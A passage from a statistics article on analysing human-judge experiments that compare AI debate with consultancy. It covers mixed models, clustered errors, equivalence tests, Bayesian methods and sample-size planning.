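An interval that allows only for variation between judges supports conclusions about other judges facing the same questions. Researchers usually also want to generalise to other questions. Psychologists have the same problem when participants respond to a set of words or faces. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, warn that averaging each participant's responses over the words or faces and then running an ordinary test can seriously inflate the rate of false positives. They suspect that this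 explains many failed replications in psychology.

Their solution is a *mixed model* with *crossed random effects*. "Crossed" means that each judge sees several questions and several judges see each question. For right-or-wrong judgments the model could be

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{ij} + u_i + v_j + w_j x_{ij},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that judge $i$ gets question $j$ right, and $x_{ij}$ is ½ for debate and −½ for consultancy. The term $u_i$ is the judge's ability, $v_j$ is how easy the question is, and $w_j$ is how much more than average debate helps on that question. If judges work under both protocols, the model also needs a term for how much debate helps each judge. The software estimates how widely these terms vary in the populations from which the judges and questions came, so the interval for $\beta_1$ allows for new judges and new questions.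 Since $\beta_1$ is a difference in log-odds, someone still has to convert it to percentage points before comparing it with a smallest effect of interest.

Judd and colleagues have seen published analyses that treat crossed data as if every participant had faced different items. These analyses in effect ignore the variation between items, although their output looks like that of a sophisticated model.

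*Two-way clustered standard errors* achieve much the same without a full model. The researchers calculate the variance of the gain three times, allowing for dependence between judgments that share a judge ($V_J$), a question ($V_Q$), or both ($V_{JQ}$). The total is

$$V = V_J + V_Q - V_{JQ}.$$

The subtraction is needed because the first two terms both count the judgments that share a judge and a question. According to *Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality* (2024), the method is justified only when a study samples or assigns its units in groups along both dimensions. When one grouping is nested within the other, as questions are within stories, clustering by the larger one is enough.

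*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that a model with random effects for questions reproduces Miller's paired and clustered estimates for two AI systems, and extends the model to any number of systems. But Miller's formulas suit a benchmark where only the questions are sampled. A study of human judges also samples people, usually fewer of them than questions.

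A third approach is the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data and recalculating the gain each time. Drawing judgments one at a time would lose the clustering by judge and question. In *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007), Owen instead draws the rows and columns of the data separately, which here means judges and questions. If one judge is drawn twice and one question three times, that judge's answer to that question counts six times. McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can be exactly right for crossed data. According to Owen and Eckles in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), this one errs slightly towards intervals that are too wide.

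### What goes wrong with five to fifteen judges

All of these methods must estimate from the data how much judges differ, and ten judges per group provide little information about that. If the true ICC is 0.026, the judges' observed scores over 20 questions will have a standard deviation of about 12 points, compared with about 10 from chance alone if all judges were equally good. A standard test for differences between judges would detect an ICC of this size only about 40% of the time.

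In about one such study in seven, the judges' scores will vary less than chance alone predicts, and the mixed model will estimate the variance between judges as zero. With five judges per group, this happens about one time in four. Statistical software warns of a *singular fit*. The model then treats all judges as equally able and produces almost the naive interval, even though it appears to have corrected for clustering. Some researchers respond to the warning by removing the judge term, which has the same effect. Ten people are too few to show that judges do not differ. It is better to report the interval for several plausible ICCs, as in the table above, or to use a Bayesian model whose prior keeps the variance away from zero.

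Clustered standard errors come with no such warning. Miller's formula doesn't correct for a small number of clusters, which hardly matters when the clusters are hundreds of passages. When the clusters are judges, with ten per group, the missing correction makes the standard error about 5% too small on average, and the multiplier of 1.96 is also too small. A nominal 95% interval would then contain the true gain about 92% of the time, or 88% with five judges per group.

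An easy remedy is to treat each judge's percentage correct as a single observation and compute an ordinary *t* interval for the difference between the two groups of ten. The *t* distribution allows for a standard error estimated from few observations, so the multiplier becomes 2.10 with ten judges per group or 2.31 with five. For the invented study with an ICC of 0.026, the interval runs from about −7.9 to +13.9 percentage points. If no two judges share a question, the interval also accounts for variation between questions, because that variation already contributes to the differences between judges' scores.

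There is "no magic number" of judges that makes the more elaborate methods reliable (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022, *Cluster-Robust Inference*). Clustered standard errors can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters (here, judges) in very favourable conditions and unreliable with 200 in bad ones. The worst cases are those where one cluster is much larger than the others or where very few clusters receive the treatment. A study has the first problem if one volunteer judged a third of all debates, and the second if it has 20 consultancy judges and three debate judges.

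MacKinnon and colleagues favour the *jackknife*, which leaves out one judge at a time and recalculates the gain. With $G$ judges, the variance is

$$\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(\hat\beta^{(g)} - \hat\beta\right)^2,$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the gain with everyone included and $\hat\beta^{(g)}$ is the gain without judge $g$. This also shows whether the result depends on one person. In *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026), which tests an economic method for comparing groups over time, the usual standard errors and a bootstrap both led to far too many false positives when there were few clusters. The jackknife did much better, though it too could fail badly when few clusters received the treatment.

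Bootstrapping can still understate the uncertainty when there are few judges. On average, a resample of ten judges drawn with replacement from ten leaves out about 35% of them, and the resulting variance is a tenth too small. Miller sees no need for a bootstrap in ordinary evaluations, because the normal approximation works when there are many questions. Bowyer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, agree that the simple bootstrap is no improvement, but they also object to the normal approximation when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. They recommend Bayesian intervals or more suitable classical methods. In the invented study, 200 judgments per group would be nearly enough for the normal approximation if they were independent, but the limiting factor is that there are only ten judges.

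The *wild cluster bootstrap* works better here, and MacKinnon and colleagues recommend it as a routine check. It keeps every judge in every sample and, for each judge, randomly flips the sign of all their deviations from the model's predictions together. For two-way clustering by judge and question with few judges, *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) suggests applying it to whichever dimension has fewer clusters, because the standard two-way method can be seriously unreliable when either dimension has few. Theorists are still working on the two-way case. *Uniform Inference for Two-Way Clustered Data* (2026) proposes randomly picking a different question for each judge, so that no two selected judgments share a judge or a question, and averaging over many repetitions. With too many repetitions, the original difficulty returns, because the error of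 the average may no longer follow a normal distribution.

### Why more questions cannot replace judges

It is tempting to make up for a shortage of judges by having each one judge more cases. Judd and colleagues' results for different designs show why this has a limit. If $J$ judges, half of them under each protocol, all judge the same $Q$ questions, the variance of the gain is approximately

$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{4\sigma_J^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{Q} + \frac{4\sigma_R^2}{JQ}.$$

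Here $\sigma_J^2$ is the variance of judges' true accuracy, $\sigma_G^2$ is the variance of the true gain across questions, and $\sigma_R^2$ is the remaining variance of a single judgment. Adding questions shrinks the second and third terms but not the first.

In the invented study with an ICC of 0.026, the first term alone gives an interval of ±6 points, so the 20 judges could not produce a narrower one however many questions they answered. With an ICC of 0.10, the limit is about ±12 points, so even with unlimited questions the study could exclude a 10-point gain only if debate did worse than consultancy in the sample. One judge can never provide more information than $1/\text{ICC}$ independent judgments, which is 38 for an ICC of 0.026 and 10 for an ICC of 0.10.

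Well before that limit, adding judges narrows the interval more than adding cases per judge. If the invented study doubles to 800 judgments by having the same judges decide 40 cases each, the interval narrows from ±10.2 points to ±8.3. If 40 judges decide 20 cases each, it narrows to ±7.2. *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?* (Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce, 2004) gives a medical example with an ICC of 0.017. A trial with four doctors would need almost 80 patients per doctor, or 320 in all, to reach 80% power. With 16 doctors, 160 patients would be enough.

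Power has a ceiling for the same reason. If debate truly raised accuracy from 75% to 83%, the invented study's power to detect it would level off at just over 70%, no matter how many questions the judges answered. Judd and colleagues find that this surprises many researchers, who assume that enough participants will always give enough power. In the psychology they review, studies are usually short of items rather than participants. One meta-analysis found an average of 80 participants per study but only 12 items.

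Online judge studies can have that problem too. Suppose 500 people all read the same ten debates and the same ten consultancies, and the true gain has a standard deviation of 15 points from question to question. The second term then makes the interval at least ±9 points, however many people take part. Judd and colleagues show that giving every participant different items is always more powerful than giving everyone the same ones, if each participant responds equally often. With 30 people and 15 responses each, that means 450 items instead of 15. Transcripts with human debaters take hours to produce, so 450 may be impractical. A compromise is to divide the judges into groups and give each group its own set of transcripts.

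### Choosing a method

None of this requires new statistics. *evalci* (2026), a Python library that calculates paired and clustered intervals for AI evaluations, consists entirely of methods that are decades old. The choice between them depends on who judged what:

| Design | Interval for the gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Different judges for each protocol, one judgment each, no shared questions or transcripts | Difference between two proportions | Few studies are this simple |
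| Different judges for each protocol, several judgments each, no questions shared between judges | *t* interval on judges' average scores | Very unequal numbers of judgments per judge |
| Every judge works under both protocols, on different questions | *t* interval on each judge's own difference | Practice, fatigue and order effects |
| Every judge answers one question before and after the protocol, no shared questions or transcripts | Interval from gains and losses | The gain includes the effect of thinking for longer |
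| Many judges share many questions or transcripts | Mixed model with judge and question effects, or two-way clustered errors | Leaving out the question effects |
| Few judges share questions or transcripts | *t* interval by judge and another by question, reporting the wider, with a jackknife or wild cluster bootstrap as a check | Even the wider interval may be too narrow |

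## Testing whether an effect is too small to matter

An ordinary significance test can reject the hypothesis that two protocols are equally accurate, but it can't confirm it. To show that debate makes no worthwhile difference, researchers need an *equivalence test*, in which they assume the difference is large enough to matter and check whether the data contradict that assumption. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims there is no worthwhile difference, so a small or noisy study makes that claim harder to establish.

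The standard version of this test comes from drug regulation. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) addresses how the US Food and Drug Administration should decide whether a generic drug reaches the same average concentration in the blood as the original. Nobody expects two products to match exactly, so medical experts set a range of tolerable differences. Schuirmann says the statistician should not set this range. In a judge study, the limits of the range are the smallest effect of interest in each direction, also called the *margin*.

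### Two one-sided tests

Let $\theta$ be the true accuracy gain, $\hat\theta$ the observed gain and $\Delta$ the margin. The procedure has two null hypotheses, one for each way in which the protocols might differ by too much:

$$H_L: \theta \le -\Delta \qquad\qquad H_U: \theta \ge \Delta.$$

Each has its own test statistic, which measures how many standard errors the observed gain lies from that limit:

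$$z_L = \frac{\hat\theta + \Delta}{\text{SE}} \qquad\qquad z_U = \frac{\hat\theta - \Delta}{\text{SE}}.$$

Researchers conclude that the protocols are equivalent only if they can reject both hypotheses. At the 5% level, that means $z_L \ge 1.645$ and $z_U \le -1.645$. The p-value of the whole procedure is the larger of the two p-values.

In the invented study, the 3-point gain from debate had a naive standard error of 4.24 points. Suppose the researchers chose a margin of 10 points in advance. The lower test passes easily, with $z_L = 13/4.24 = 3.07$ and a p-value of 0.001. The upper test gives $z_U = -7/4.24 = -1.65$ and a p-value of about 0.049. The protocols therefore narrowly qualify as equivalent under the naive analysis.

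Applying the design effect of about 1.5 for clustering by judge, however, raises the standard error to 5.18 points, which makes $z_U$ −1.35 and p about 0.09 (or about 0.10 with a *t* distribution, which is more appropriate for ten judges per group). The researchers can no longer rule out a gain of 10 points. If they had ignored the clustering, they would have mistaken an inconclusive result for evidence that debate doesn't help much.

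Running two tests doesn't require a correction. The true gain can't be both above +10 and below −10, so at most one of the null hypotheses is true. The procedure wrongly declares equivalence only if it rejects the true one, which happens at most 5% of the time if the standard error is right.

The same procedure can be carried out with a confidence interval. Rearranging the two conditions gives

$$-\Delta \le \hat\theta - 1.645\,\text{SE} \quad\text{and}\quad \hat\theta + 1.645\,\text{SE} \le \Delta,$$

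which means that the 90% interval lies inside the margins. It is a 90% interval because each test leaves 5% in one tail. In the invented study, the naive 90% interval runs from −4.0 to just under +10.0 points, and the corrected one from −5.5 to +11.5.

Some guides are stricter. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) requires the whole 95% interval to lie inside the margins, which lowers the maximum rate of false equivalence claims to 2.5%. With a margin of 12 points, for example, the corrected study would pass on its 90% interval but fail on its 95% interval, which reaches +13.2. Researchers should therefore choose both the confidence level and the margin in advance.

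If the standard error is more than $\Delta/1.645$, or 6.1 points for a margin of 10, the 90% interval is wider than the range between the margins and no result can pass. With an ICC of 0.10, the invented study would have a standard error of 7.2 points, so even identical scores in the two groups wouldn't establish equivalence. Schuirmann considered this a virtue, writing that "there is such a thing as an inadequate study". He criticised a rival method, by Hauck and Anderson, that used the difference between the two p-values. With p-values of 0.44 and 0.40, neither test comes close to rejecting, but their difference is 0.04, so the method declares equivalence.

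For very small samples, Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, recommend the "optimal" test, which is more defensible. It keeps the 5% error rate, but some results can pass however large the standard error is. With a standard error of 7.2 points and a margin of 10, the observed difference would have to be within about 1.2 points of zero. That would happen 13% of the time if the true gain were zero and 5% of the time if it were 10 points, so passing would be weak evidence. The observed 3-point gain fails this test too.

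### Four verdicts

Lakens recommends reading an equivalence test alongside the ordinary test against zero, using the 95% interval to check for a difference from zero and the 90% interval to check for equivalence. The table gives one invented case of each verdict for a margin of 10 points. In the first three cases, all judgments are independent.

| Verdict | Accuracy and sample | 90% interval | 95% interval | Reason |
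|---|---|---|---|---|
| A difference that matters | 60% to 80%, 400 judgments per condition | +14.8 to +25.2 | +13.8 to +26.2 | Every plausible gain is above 10 |
| A difference too small to matter | 75% to 79%, 1,600 per condition | +1.6 to +6.4 | +1.1 to +6.9 | Excludes zero, but also ±10 |
| Equivalence | 75% to 76%, 400 per condition | −4.0 to +6.0 | −5.0 to +7.0 | Includes zero and excludes ±10 |
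| Inconclusive | 75% to 78%, 200 per condition from 20 judges | −5.5 to +11.5 | −7.2 to +13.2 | Includes both zero and +10 |

An ordinary significance test would count both of the last two cases as null results, although only the equivalent one is informative. It would also count both of the first two as successes, although 4 points is less than this lab cares about.

An effect can be statistically significant and fail an equivalence test without being shown to be large enough to matter. If debate raises accuracy from 75% to 85%, with 200 independent judgments per condition, the 95% interval for the increase runs from 2.2 to 17.8 percentage points. Debate helps, but it's unclear from the data whether it helps enough to matter. To address this, *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* (Isager and Fitzgerald, 2024) supplements the usual test of whether an effect lies within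 the margin with tests of whether it lies beyond the margin in either direction.

Equivalence is also easier to conclude from a badly run experiment, because carelessness tends to shrink differences. Suppose debate would raise attentive judges' accuracy from 60% to 72%, but half of the judges click at random. Average accuracy then rises only from 55% to 61%, and a large enough study will rule out a gain of 10 points. That result is correct for this mixture of judges, but it would mislead a lab that employs attentive ones. Lakens sees no complete solution to this problem. Sharing the materials lets others check how well the experiment was designed, but a sceptic's only remedy is an independent replication. He also warns that an equivalence result applies to one version of a treatment and one measure.

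### When only one direction matters

A lab deciding whether to pay for debate may only need to know whether debate could help by 10 points or more, not whether debate and consultancy are equivalent. The test of $H_U$ is enough for that. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) uses the term *practical non-superiority* for the conclusion that a benefit is smaller than such a threshold.

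Lakens discusses a psychology study which reported that exposure to organic food made people's moral judgments much harsher. In a larger replication, the two groups differed by 0.03 points on a seven-point scale, and the test against an upper limit of 0.384 points gave p = 0.004. Both one-sided tests were significant, but Lakens notes that the test against the upper limit would have been enough, since the main prediction was that the effect fell below that limit.

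Rejecting $H_U$ shows that a protocol does not help by $\Delta$ or more, but not that it is harmless. Suppose judges had scored 65% with debate and 75% with consultancy, with 200 independent judgments each. The data would strongly exclude a 10-point gain from debate, but the 90% interval for the difference would run from −17.5 to −2.5 points, so debate would have made judges less accurate.

The claim that a protocol does no serious harm needs the other test, of $H_L$, and its own margin. Medical researchers call this *non-inferiority*. It suits a lab that wants to replace an expensive protocol with a cheaper one and can tolerate a small loss. In the corrected invented study, the p-value for excluding a loss of 10 points is 0.006, so the researchers can say that debate doesn't cost 10 points even though they can't say that it doesn't gain 10. With a stricter limit of 5 points, p is 0.06 and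 the study fails to show non-inferiority as well. (The names are easy to confuse. Lakens calls the test against the upper limit a test for "inferiority", which is nearly the opposite of a non-inferiority test.)

Dropping the lower test doesn't change the result of the invented study, because the observed gain was positive and the upper test was the harder one to pass. But the choice can matter a great deal when planning a study. If the true gain is zero and the standard error is 5.18 points, a study has a 61% chance of excluding a 10-point gain but only a 23% chance of establishing equivalence in both directions. Researchers who decide that they never cared about harm only after seeing a negative gain are choosing the test that is easier to pass.

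### Bayesian alternatives

None of these tests gives the probability that the gain is small. Bayesian methods do, but they need a *prior*, a distribution describing which gains were plausible before the study. These methods then use the data to update the prior into a *posterior* distribution.

The most direct summary is the posterior probability that the gain lies within the margins. With a flat prior, this is 91% in the corrected invented study, and the probability of a gain above 10 points is 9%, the same as the one-sided p-value. The probability that the gain lies within the margins rises to 99% for a sceptic whose prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, and falls to 83% for an optimist whose prior has the same standard deviation but is centred on a gain of 10 points.

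A stricter method requires the 95% *highest density interval*, which contains the most plausible values in the posterior, to lie entirely within the margins. Its users call the range between the margins the *region of practical equivalence*, or ROPE. With the flat prior, the interval is −7.2 to +13.2, so the study fails this test.

The *Bayes factor* measures something else: how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. For example, it can compare gains within the margins with gains outside them. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) links this to the posterior probabilities. The Bayes factor is the posterior odds that the gain lies within the margins, divided by the prior odds. Researchers can also compare a gain of exactly zero with a distribution of positive gains in which smaller ones are more likely.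 The results for the invented study depend heavily on how large the expected gains are:

| Standard deviation of the prior, centred on zero | Posterior probability of a gain within ±10 points | Bayes factor for "within ±10" over "outside" | Bayes factor for "exactly zero" over "a positive gain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 99% | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 points | 95% | 8.5 | 1.4 |
| 50 points | 91% | 52 | 5.7 |

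(The last column uses only the positive half of each prior.) As the prior widens, the posterior probability that the gain is small goes down while the Bayes factors in favour of a small gain go up. A prior with a standard deviation of 50 points puts 84% of its probability outside the margins, so the data greatly raise the probability of a small gain but still leave it lower than a narrower prior would. Such a prior also makes little sense here, because no protocol can add more than 25 points to an accuracy of 75%. A common rule of thumb treats a Bayes factor of 3 as noteworthy. With the invented data, the Bayes factor in favour of "exactly zero" reaches 3 when the prior's standard deviation is about 26 points.

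The conclusion can also depend on the prior when the data are real. In *Improving Inferences about Null Effects with Bayes Factors and Equivalence Tests*, Lakens, McLatchie and colleagues reanalysed a study in which older men chose to distract themselves from unpleasant pictures in 32% of trials and younger men in 34%. With a prior based only on the largest difference the scale allows, the data were 7.7 times more probable if there was no difference than if there was one. With a prior based on an earlier study, which had found a difference of 8 percentage points, the ratio fell to about 2.4, which they considered inconclusive. An equivalence test with a margin of 8.8 percentage points was also inconclusive (p = 0.074). They recommend reporting the range of priors for which the conclusion holds.

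Some methodologists prefer Bayes factors for small studies because equivalence tests so rarely pass. Campbell and Gustafson repeated a large simulation study that had favoured Bayes factors, but set every method to the same maximum rate of false equivalence claims. The optimal test, the Bayes factor and the ROPE method then had almost identical power, so the Bayes factor's apparent advantage had come from tolerating more errors. In the original simulations, the usual Bayes factor thresholds of 3 and 10 had produced false positive rates above 60% in some cases. To keep the rate at 5%, Campbell and Gustafson needed thresholds from 4 to 196, depending on the sample size, margin and prior.

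Switching to Bayesian methods will not make up for having too few judges. They are useful when there is real prior information, such as several earlier debate experiments, and when a decision-maker wants a probability. The standard error still has to account for clustering. Otherwise the posterior would be overconfident, just as a test that ignores clustering would be.

### Why power after the fact does not help

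Researchers who get a null result sometimes try to interpret it by calculating the study's power afterwards. The most common version, *observed power*, assumes that the true effect equals the observed one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles in 19 journals that recommended some form of after-the-fact power calculation, and two journals whose policy was to request them.

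Observed power contains no information that the p-value doesn't already contain. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, it depends only on $z$, the observed gain divided by its standard error:

$$\text{observed power} = \Phi(|z| - 1.96) + \Phi(-|z| - 1.96),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The p-value is also a function of $|z|$ alone, so each can be calculated from the other. The corrected invented study has $z = 0.58$, which gives a p-value of 0.56 and an observed power of 9%. A p-value of 0.30 always gives 18%, and one of 0.05 gives 50%. Every non-significant result from this test therefore has an observed power of 50% or less. Nobody can use it to show that a null result came from a powerful study, and "our observed power was only 9%" is just another way of reporting p = 0.56.

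A more tempting version, the "power approach", calculates the power to detect the smallest effect of interest. If that power was at least 80%, it treats a non-significant result as evidence against the effect. Drug regulators used this approach before Schuirmann's procedure replaced it. It can declare equivalence when the data are too weak to support the claim, and fail to declare it when a larger study does support it. Suppose the smallest gain of interest is 10 points, and a study finds a gain of 6 with a standard error of 3.2. The result isn't significant (p = 0.06), and the power to detect a 10-point gain was 88%, so the power approach concludes that the gain is below 10. But the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to +12.3, and the 90% interval also includes 10. A study four times as large that finds the same 6 points has a 90% interval from +3.4 to +8.6, which excludes a 10-point gain. The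 power approach doesn't declare equivalence here, because the result is significantly different from zero.

Schuirmann calculated how often the power approach declares equivalence when the true difference is at the margin. The maximum rate was 6% for a study with about a dozen subjects and rose to 12% for larger ones, with a limit of 20%. His own procedure never exceeds the chosen 5%.

Hoenig and Heisey's critics defend some uses of power after data collection. *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016), on the blog Replication Index, accepts that observed power is often uninformative for a single test but objects to extending the criticism to every calculation based on observed effects. *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026), on the same blog, also argues that such calculations are not automatically invalid. For instance, a reader can reasonably calculate after a study that ten judges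 per group were too few to detect a 10-point gain reliably. This calculation evaluates the design, using an effect size chosen for reasons other than the observed result. A reader still needs the interval to find out which gains the data exclude.

### The objection that margins are arbitrary

Researchers have to choose the margin for an equivalence test. In *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, Campbell and Gustafson (2018) explain that the test has little power if the margin is too small, while a claim of equivalence is meaningless if the margin is too large. Researchers can justify a margin by considering costs, the room for improvement or comparisons with simpler aids, but reasonable people will still disagree about where to set it.

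A researcher who reports "no effect" because p is above 0.05, without choosing a margin, is in practice treating every gain the study failed to detect as negligible. This amounts to using an unstated margin, which widens as the study becomes less precise. In the corrected version of the invented study, any observed gain below 10.2 points would have been non-significant. With half as many judges, the limit would be over 14 points.

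Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, accept that margins are rarely easy to justify and propose reporting the smallest margin that the data support. For an ordinary two-sided equivalence test, this is approximately

$$\hat\Delta = |\hat\theta| + 1.645\,\text{SE},$$

or 11.5 points for the corrected invented study. A lab that needs a gain of 15 points can then drop debate, and one that would pay for 10 points knows that the question is still open. Koobs and Koning argue that such a limit is more useful than a verdict at one fixed margin because the cost of a wrong decision usually grows gradually with the size of the effect. If the lab rejects debate, the limit tells it that it is probably giving up fewer than 11.5 correct answers per hundred.

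The idea of calculating a limit from the data dates back to the 1970s, but regulators adopted fixed margins, and many statisticians have treated the data-based limit as only descriptive. According to Koobs and Koning, critics object that the data always pass a margin calculated from them, and that an identical experiment would pass the same margin only half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that the critics are judging a confidence limit as if it were a test. The limit will be above the true effect in at least 95% of studies, which is also a formal guarantee.

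That guarantee holds only if the researcher chooses the confidence level in advance. With a 10% error rate instead of 5%, the invented study's limit falls from 11.5 to 9.6 points. A researcher who switches to the higher error rate because 9.6 is below 10 loses the guarantee. Koobs and Koning develop a version based on *e-values*, a different measure of evidence, that lets researchers choose the level after seeing the data.

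AI researchers have begun to report limits of this kind. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, gives the tightest margin its data support, with standard errors that allow for clustering. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such limits "exclusion bounds" to distinguish them from equivalence within a margin set in advance. In one replication with 33 observations, the bound was 0.43 standard deviations, and the paper treats the result as inconclusive because a margin that wide would be hard to defend.

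## How many judges and judgments an informative null needs

A confidence interval narrows only with the square root of the sample size, so halving its width takes four times as many judgments. Researchers can therefore work out before the first debate whether a null result could be informative.

### Detecting a gain and ruling one out

Suppose that judges' true accuracy is $p_1$ with consultancy and $p_2$ with debate, and that each condition, or *arm*, has $n$ independent judgments. To detect the difference with a two-sided test, researchers need

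$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the significance level, $\beta$ is the false negative rate, and each $z$ is a percentile of the normal distribution. At the 5% level with 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. If the true gain is 0.84 standard errors above the 1.96 needed for significance, the observed one will clear that threshold four times in five.

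For equivalence within a margin $\Delta$, when both arms have the same true accuracy $p$, the formula that Lakens gives becomes

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta/2})^2\,p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}.$$

The $z$ values are now 1.645 and 1.28. The table uses both formulas with 75% baseline accuracy and 80% power. The last three columns assume two person-hours per debate and a design effect of 1.49, which comes from 20 judgments per judge and an ICC of 0.026.

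| Goal | Independent judgments per arm | With clustering | Judges per arm | Hours for the debate arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a 10-point gain | 247 | 370 | 19 | 740 |
| Detect a 5-point gain | 1,091 | 1,630 | 82 | 3,260 |
| Show equivalence within 10 points | 321 | 480 | 24 | 960 |
| Show equivalence within 5 points | 1,285 | 1,920 | 96 | 3,840 |

The two-hour figure is a rough estimate by one of the researchers who worked on the 2023 New York University debates. Even without clustering, 1,285 debates would take about 2,600 hours, and the consultancy arm would add more. At $20 an hour, the debates alone would cost over $50,000.

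Equivalence takes more judgments partly because the study has to exclude losses as well as gains. Random error in either direction can make the test fail, so the formula allows only a 10% chance of failure on each side. Judgments also vary less at 85% accuracy than at 75%, so a study in which debate really helps has slightly less noise than one in which it makes no difference. Lakens calls the extra requirement slight, and it is in his standardized examples, where an equivalence test for an effect of 0.3 standard deviations needs 191 people per group and a test for a difference needs 176.

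*Superiority and non-inferiority*, an article on clinical trials, argues that the two problems are symmetrical when only one direction matters. If the margin equals the gain researchers hope to detect and both analyses use two-sided 95% intervals, the sample sizes are the same, apart from small differences for yes-or-no outcomes. Here, excluding a 10-point gain takes about 294 judgments per arm with a two-sided 95% interval, or 232 with the one-sided 5% test.

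Equivalence is much harder to show in practice because the true gain is rarely exactly zero. A real gain makes a difference easier to detect, but makes it harder to show that the difference is too small to matter. With a margin of 10 points, the requirement grows from 321 judgments per arm to about 455 if debate truly adds 3 points, 860 if it adds 5 and 5,100 if it adds 8. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian veterinary institute, describes the same steep rise as the true difference approaches the margin. *Through the looking glass*, a guide to non-inferiority trials, points out that the required sample drops considerably if the new treatment is a little better than the old one. Similarly, if debate truly makes judges 3 points worse, excluding a 10-point gain takes only about 140 judgments per arm.

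### What 200 judgments per arm can show

The same formulas also give the power of a study whose size is fixed. With 200 independent judgments per arm and a baseline of 75%, the power is about 71% for a 10-point gain and 22% for a 5-point gain. If debate truly adds 5 points, nearly four in five such studies will produce a null result. With a design effect of 1.49, power falls to 54% for the 10-point gain and 17% for the 5-point gain.

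The same study is even less able to show that debate doesn't matter. Even if the true gain is zero and the judgments are independent, it has only a 49% chance of establishing equivalence within 10 points. It can't establish equivalence within 5 points, because its 90% interval extends about 7 points on either side of the estimate.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, because early false positives would set bad precedents in a young field. At that level, detecting a 10-point gain takes 419 independent judgments per arm instead of 247. A study with only 200 per arm has a 39% chance of detecting it, so a null result is even less informative under the stricter threshold.

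### Why significant results from small studies are too large

When a small study does reach significance, it tends to exaggerate the effect. With 200 judgments per arm and a true gain of 5 points, an observed gain has to be over 8 points to be significant, so every significant gain in debate's favour will be an overestimate. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a *Type M* (magnitude) *error* and measure it by the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. Here the ratio is 2.1, so the true gain of 5 points would appear in significant results as 10.6 points on average. Clustering raises the ratio to about 2.5. With 80% power it would be only 1.12, and Gelman and Carlin find that serious exaggeration starts when power falls below about 50%.

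This affects null results because researchers often plan a replication around the published effect. Suppose a study reports a 10.6-point gain, and a replication collects about 220 judgments per arm to have 80% power to detect it. If the true gain is 5 points, the power is only 24%, and the replication will probably find no significant gain even though debate works. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) notes that replications sized to detect the original estimate generally have less power than planned. According to the 2026 guidelines, replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals.

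Gelman and Carlin also object to planning a study around the smallest effect that would matter, because the true effect may be smaller. This objection is fair for studies that seek a significant result. It has less force for an equivalence test, which treats the smallest effect of interest as a value to rule out rather than a guess about the true effect. Researchers planning an equivalence test instead need to defend the assumption that the true gain is zero.

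### Planning by simulation

The formulas don't cover a study in which judges share questions, some judges do more work than others and the analysis uses a mixed model. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend simulation instead:

1. Assume a true gain, and assume how much judges and questions vary.
2. Generate an artificial dataset of the planned size.
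3. Run the planned analysis on it.
4. Repeat thousands of times and count how often the result is significant in the right direction.

To plan an equivalence test, researchers instead count how often the 90% interval lies inside the margins. Card and colleagues advise repeating this count under a range of assumptions, since nobody knows the true values.

Card and colleagues simulated studies in which people rate computer-generated text. The most common design at a leading language-research conference in 2019 used three workers and 100 items. With typical variation between workers, it had adequate power only for differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale. Card and colleagues suggested using more workers per item, but the advice seems to have had little effect. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 and found that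 none had used a power analysis to choose its sample size. The median was still three annotators, with 170 samples. Most of the people in these surveys were rating text, not deciding which answer was true, so the surveys don't measure the power of debate studies. They suggest, though, that researchers who come to debate studies from this field will have had few examples of power analysis to follow.

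Studies of people using AI advice are often small too. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 users per study. Of the 21 purely quantitative studies with 16 or fewer participants, only six acknowledged sample size as a limitation.

Two papers show better ways to choose a sample size. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment on when people change their minds to agree with an AI. The researchers fitted a mixed model to a pilot with 57 people, kept its estimates of how the data vary, and replaced its estimated effects with target values. This avoids planning around an exaggerated pilot result. They then simulated studies of 100 to 500 people and chose 300. Radiology studies are even more similar to studies with judges and questions, because several doctors read the same set of scans. *Multireader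 sample size program for diagnostic studies* describes software that calculates the required numbers of readers and cases together, including for non-inferiority tests.

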